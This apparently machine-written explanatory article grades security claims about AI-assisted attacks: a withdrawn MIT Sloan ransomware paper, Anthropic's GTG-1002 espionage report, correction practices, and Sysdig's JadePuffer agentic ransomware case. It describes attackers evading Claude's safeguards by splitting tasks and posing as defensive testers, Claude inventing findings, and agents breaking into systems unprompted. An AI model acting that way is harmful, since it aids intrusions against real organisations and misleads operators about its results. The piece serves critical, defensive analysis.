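The criticism came at the end of October, more than six months after the paper's cover date. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, called it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI but gave no evidence. He said the claim was also untrue, citing his own monitoring of many of the groups. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, wrote that he had burst out laughing at the title and laughed even harder at the methodology.

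Readers could check Beaumont's first objection for themselves. His second is harder to verify, because even someone who follows a gang closely can't see whether its members ask a chatbot for help. But the authors had made the claim, so he didn't need to disprove it. Hutchins's laughter pointed readers to the right part of the paper, though it wasn't an argument. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, reported the most useful criticism on 30 October. The authors had cited advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA as evidence, but none of them mentions AI.

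#### What a reader could have found on the first day

Readers could have found the paper's main problem in April by adding up one column of figures. Near the end of the ransomware section, the paper lists ten groups and the number of attacks by each. The 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811, the figure given as the "total recorded ransomware events". That total therefore covered only these ten groups. The 2,272 "AI" attacks are all the attacks by eight of the ten.

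| Groups | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as using AI? | Source cited beside the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit, RansomHub, BlackBasta, ALPHV | 1,707 | Yes | CISA advisories |
| Akira, Cactus, DragonForce, Funksec | 565 | Yes | Security companies' pages and a website about Akira |
| Play, Medusa | 539 | No | None |
| Total | 2,811 | | |

The 80.83 percent is therefore the share of eight groups in a sample of ten, and it doesn't measure what share of all ransomware attacks involved AI. The authors also label all ten groups "AI associated" in the list's heading, in which case the figure should have been 100 percent.

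The paper's sources were as weak as its arithmetic. Three quarters of the supposed AI attacks depend on the CISA advisories. The title of the page cited for Akira describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a forecast, not evidence about 2024. Only the source for Funksec, from the security company Check Point, calls the group's ransomware AI-powered in its title, and Funksec accounts for 74 attacks, less than 3 percent of the total. The paper also cited a Microsoft post and a GitHub list for a longer table of attackers, but didn't tie either to a particular ransomware group.

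Readers could spot some of the warning signs without doing any arithmetic. The paper gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading attacks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered malware. It explained how the Clop ransomware selects files, then immediately repeated the explanation in nearly the same words. It also swapped the counts for ALPHV and BlackBasta between the text and a table, which doesn't change the total but suggests that nobody had proofread the numbers.

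#### How MIT Sloan withdrew it

MIT Sloan took the paper down and said in a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told the press that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is growing, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies can prepare. The authors had no basis for a figure with two decimal places if they still needed to find a way to measure AI use.

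According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, MIT Sloan also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Readers couldn't tell from either change which claim was in doubt. Someone who had quoted the 80 percent figure in a budget request could have read the note and concluded that a newer figure was coming.

MIT has been more open about another paper, a preprint on AI and scientific discovery by a former doctoral student. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT named the preprint and explained that it had acted to limit the effects of misconduct. Critics said the ransomware paper used bad methods and served as marketing, so a notice that severe would have been out of place. One sentence asking people not to cite the 80 percent figure would have been enough.

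### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Two weeks after Gooding's article, Beaumont was criticizing another report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It described a campaign that Anthropic had detected in mid-September. Anthropic called the attackers GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations and had broken into a handful.

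The attackers got around Claude's training by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless and by claiming to run defensive tests for a security company. People chose the targets and approved each move to a riskier stage. Between approvals, Claude looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

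#### The missing indicators

Indicators of compromise are traces of an intrusion that other defenders can search for, such as the internet address of the attacker's server or the hash of a malicious file. If a company finds one in its own logs, the same attacker may have broken into its systems too. Matches at several companies would also be independent evidence that the campaign took place.

heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic published no indicators and that Beaumont criticized the omission. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who posts as Kostas T and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

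Anthropic didn't explain the omission in its report. It wrote that it had notified the authorities and industry partners, had shared information with affected organizations "where appropriate", and was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defenses. Private warnings help the victims Anthropic knew about but can't reach any it missed. Publishing an address can tip off attackers, though these attackers presumably knew they had been detected once Anthropic banned their accounts.

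Anthropic described dedicated machines that the group used to run commands and a system that received signals from targets. If it had published the addresses of those servers, defenders could have searched their logs for them. Hashes of the group's tools would have been less useful, because the group relied mainly on open-source testing tools, and a hash of one would also match copies used by legitimate testers.

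#### Doubts about the account itself

Other critics questioned Anthropic's account of the campaign. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else can. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

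Anthropic had something to gain, since it sells AI for cyber defense and recommended such uses in the report, and LeCun worked for a competitor. Neither interest shows whether the campaign happened. Anthropic also made its own product look worse by disclosing that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

SC Media asked more useful questions. A handful of successes in 30 attempts is a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent, which could mean that the targets' defenses worked or that the AI wasn't very good at hacking. At the time, Anthropic hadn't explained how it traced the attack to China, and no government had publicly confirmed the attribution.

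The 80 to 90 percent estimate is the hardest part to check, because Anthropic didn't say what it is a percentage of. In one example, Claude works for 1 to 4 hours and a person spends 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude works for 2 to 6 hours and the person spends 5 to 20 minutes. The person's share of the time is between about 1 and 14 percent, while Anthropic put human effort at 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic may have included the time people spent preparing the campaign, or it may have measured something other than time.

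Anthropic also claimed that the pace of the attack "proves" that the AI worked autonomously. A rate of several requests per second rules out a person typing each one. But people wrote the software that sent those requests, so the rate doesn't show how many decisions Claude made.

#### The correction and the later evidence

In the blog post accompanying the report, Anthropic at first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", and added a dated note at the end of the post with both wordings. The full report already referred to multiple operations per second, so a reader who compared the two documents could have caught the mistake.

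Later evidence has made the general claim easier to believe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, which makes Tentler's doubt about what models will do for an attacker much less persuasive. But those agents ran on newer models, and their attack can't confirm what Claude did in September 2025.

MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods, also has an entry on the campaign. The entry attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording, but otherwise follows Anthropic's account closely, so it isn't an independent source.

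### How corrections reach readers, or fail to

Anthropic's note is a good model for correcting a post or whitepaper because it gives the date, the old wording and the new wording. When authors change the text without saying so, people who quoted the first version look careless or dishonest. If a paper is too flawed to correct, its page should stay online with a notice that lists the claims in doubt.

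A CVE record can also turn out to be wrong. The flaw may not exist, or two researchers may have received separate identifiers for the same one. The CVE Program keeps such a record but marks it as rejected, and never reuses its number. If a vendor and a researcher disagree about whether a flaw is real, the program can mark the record as disputed. The program may reject a CVE after a whitepaper has cited it as proof, so readers should check the current record.

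An advisory needs updating when someone gets around the fix, as Meged did repeatedly with Anthropic's coding agent and Zenity did with Perplexity's browser. The vendor may edit the original advisory or issue a new one with a new CVE. If it only issues a new one, customers who find the old page will install the version listed there and think they are safe. The old advisory should say at the top that the fix was incomplete and list the version that works.

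Talks are the hardest to correct because the conference controls the video and the speaker can't change what they said on stage. A note under the video helps a little, but it is lost when someone copies the recording or quotes from it. Black Hat's videos can take months to appear, so a speaker who finds an error in the autumn may still have time to ask for a note before most people see the talk. The speaker can also replace the slides with a dated, corrected version.

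None of these corrections changes what other people have already written. For example, removing the ransomware paper did not change the articles that had repeated its figure.

#### Machine-written reviews

Some sites now publish AI-written reviews of conference talks. Conference Intel's page on *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk by NVIDIA's AI Red Team at Black Hat USA 2025, includes a section labeled "AI review". The review calls the demonstrations "competent" and says listeners could have assembled the material from existing public research, but it doesn't name any of that research. Nothing on the page suggests that anyone reran the attacks. The page also mentions a CVE for one of the flaws, which is far better evidence than the review's praise or criticism.

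Reporters have also treated a model's output as settling whether a claim is true. TechRadar and Techzine both noted that Google's AI search feature had found no support for the 80 percent figure. The feature's answer was correct, but it may only have summarized what critics had already said.

### Grading a new report

A reader can grade each claim in a new report:

- **Demonstrated:** someone with no stake in the claim has confirmed it, the party it embarrasses has admitted it, or readers can check it themselves.
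- **Plausible but unverified:** the evidence fits the claim and comes from someone in a position to know, but only the people making the claim have seen it.
- **Unsupported:** the evidence is missing, contradicts the claim or is about something else.

Google confirmed the flaw in its coding agent in an advisory, so that claim is demonstrated. The claims about GTG-1002 are plausible but unverified. The 80 percent figure for ransomware is unsupported, but it could still be right, since nobody knows the true number.

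To reach a grade, a reader can take these steps:

1. **Separate the claims.** An announcement often combines a solid finding with a much bigger conclusion. The wording should come from the body of the report, because headlines tend to be stronger.
2. **Open the cited sources.** Even a search for the word "AI" in the CISA advisories would have exposed the ransomware paper.
3. **Redo the arithmetic.** For a percentage, the reader should find out what the authors counted and what they left out of the total.
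4. **Count the original sources.** Ten articles about one company's blog post are still one source.
5. **Look for concessions and replies.** Authors often state the most important limit in an interview or a footnote.
6. **Grade each claim and write down the date.** New evidence may change the grade.

#### JadePuffer

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig published its analysis of an attack by someone it calls JadePuffer. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Michael Clark of Sysdig said the attack was "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making". The attacker got in through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications, then moved to a database server, encrypted data and left a ransom demand.

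Sysdig's evidence is that the attacker ran more than 600 pieces of code in quick succession. Many included plain-language notes on their purpose, which language models routinely add and human attackers rarely write. When one step failed, the attacker ran a corrected version 31 seconds later. The notes suggest a model wrote the code, but a person could still have been running it. The 31-second repair is better evidence that an agent was in control, because a person would have struggled to read the error, fix the code and rerun it that quickly.

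In the same interview, Clark said that a person had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also used a database password that it hadn't found on the victim's systems, so someone had probably stolen it earlier.

Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) adds that the operator looked unskilled. The attacker had stored no decryption keys and provided no bitcoin address, so a victim could not have paid the ransom or decrypted the data.

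| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Langflow flaw lets a stranger run code without logging in | It has a CVE from 2025, and anyone can test an old version | Demonstrated |
| An AI agent carried out most of the steps after the break-in | The notes, the speed and the 31-second repair, all observed by Sysdig | Plausible but unverified |
| The attack involved no human | Clark says a person prepared it and chose the victim | Unsupported |
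| It was the first of its kind | Sysdig knows of no earlier case | Plausible but unverified |
| Running a full ransomware operation now takes no more skill than paying for an agent | One attack, whose operator had no working way to collect a ransom | Unsupported |

Several other organizations have written about JadePuffer, but they don't add much evidence. *Ransomware*, an entry in the security company WatchGuard's list of threats, describes the attack as happening "without human intervention", but also says that most of what is known comes from Sysdig. Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026) was open for public comment until 8 August. Commenters could test its reasoning but not inspect the victim's logs. Brandefense (2026), last updated on 18 October, warned that only one vendor had reported the incident and no independent authority had confirmed it.

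Unlike Anthropic, Sysdig published indicators of compromise, so other companies can search their records for the same attacker. A match, or an account from the victim, could help confirm that an agent did most of the work. Sysdig has since reported that the same operator returned with ransomware that destroys trained AI models. That report comes from the same team, so it doesn't raise the grade.
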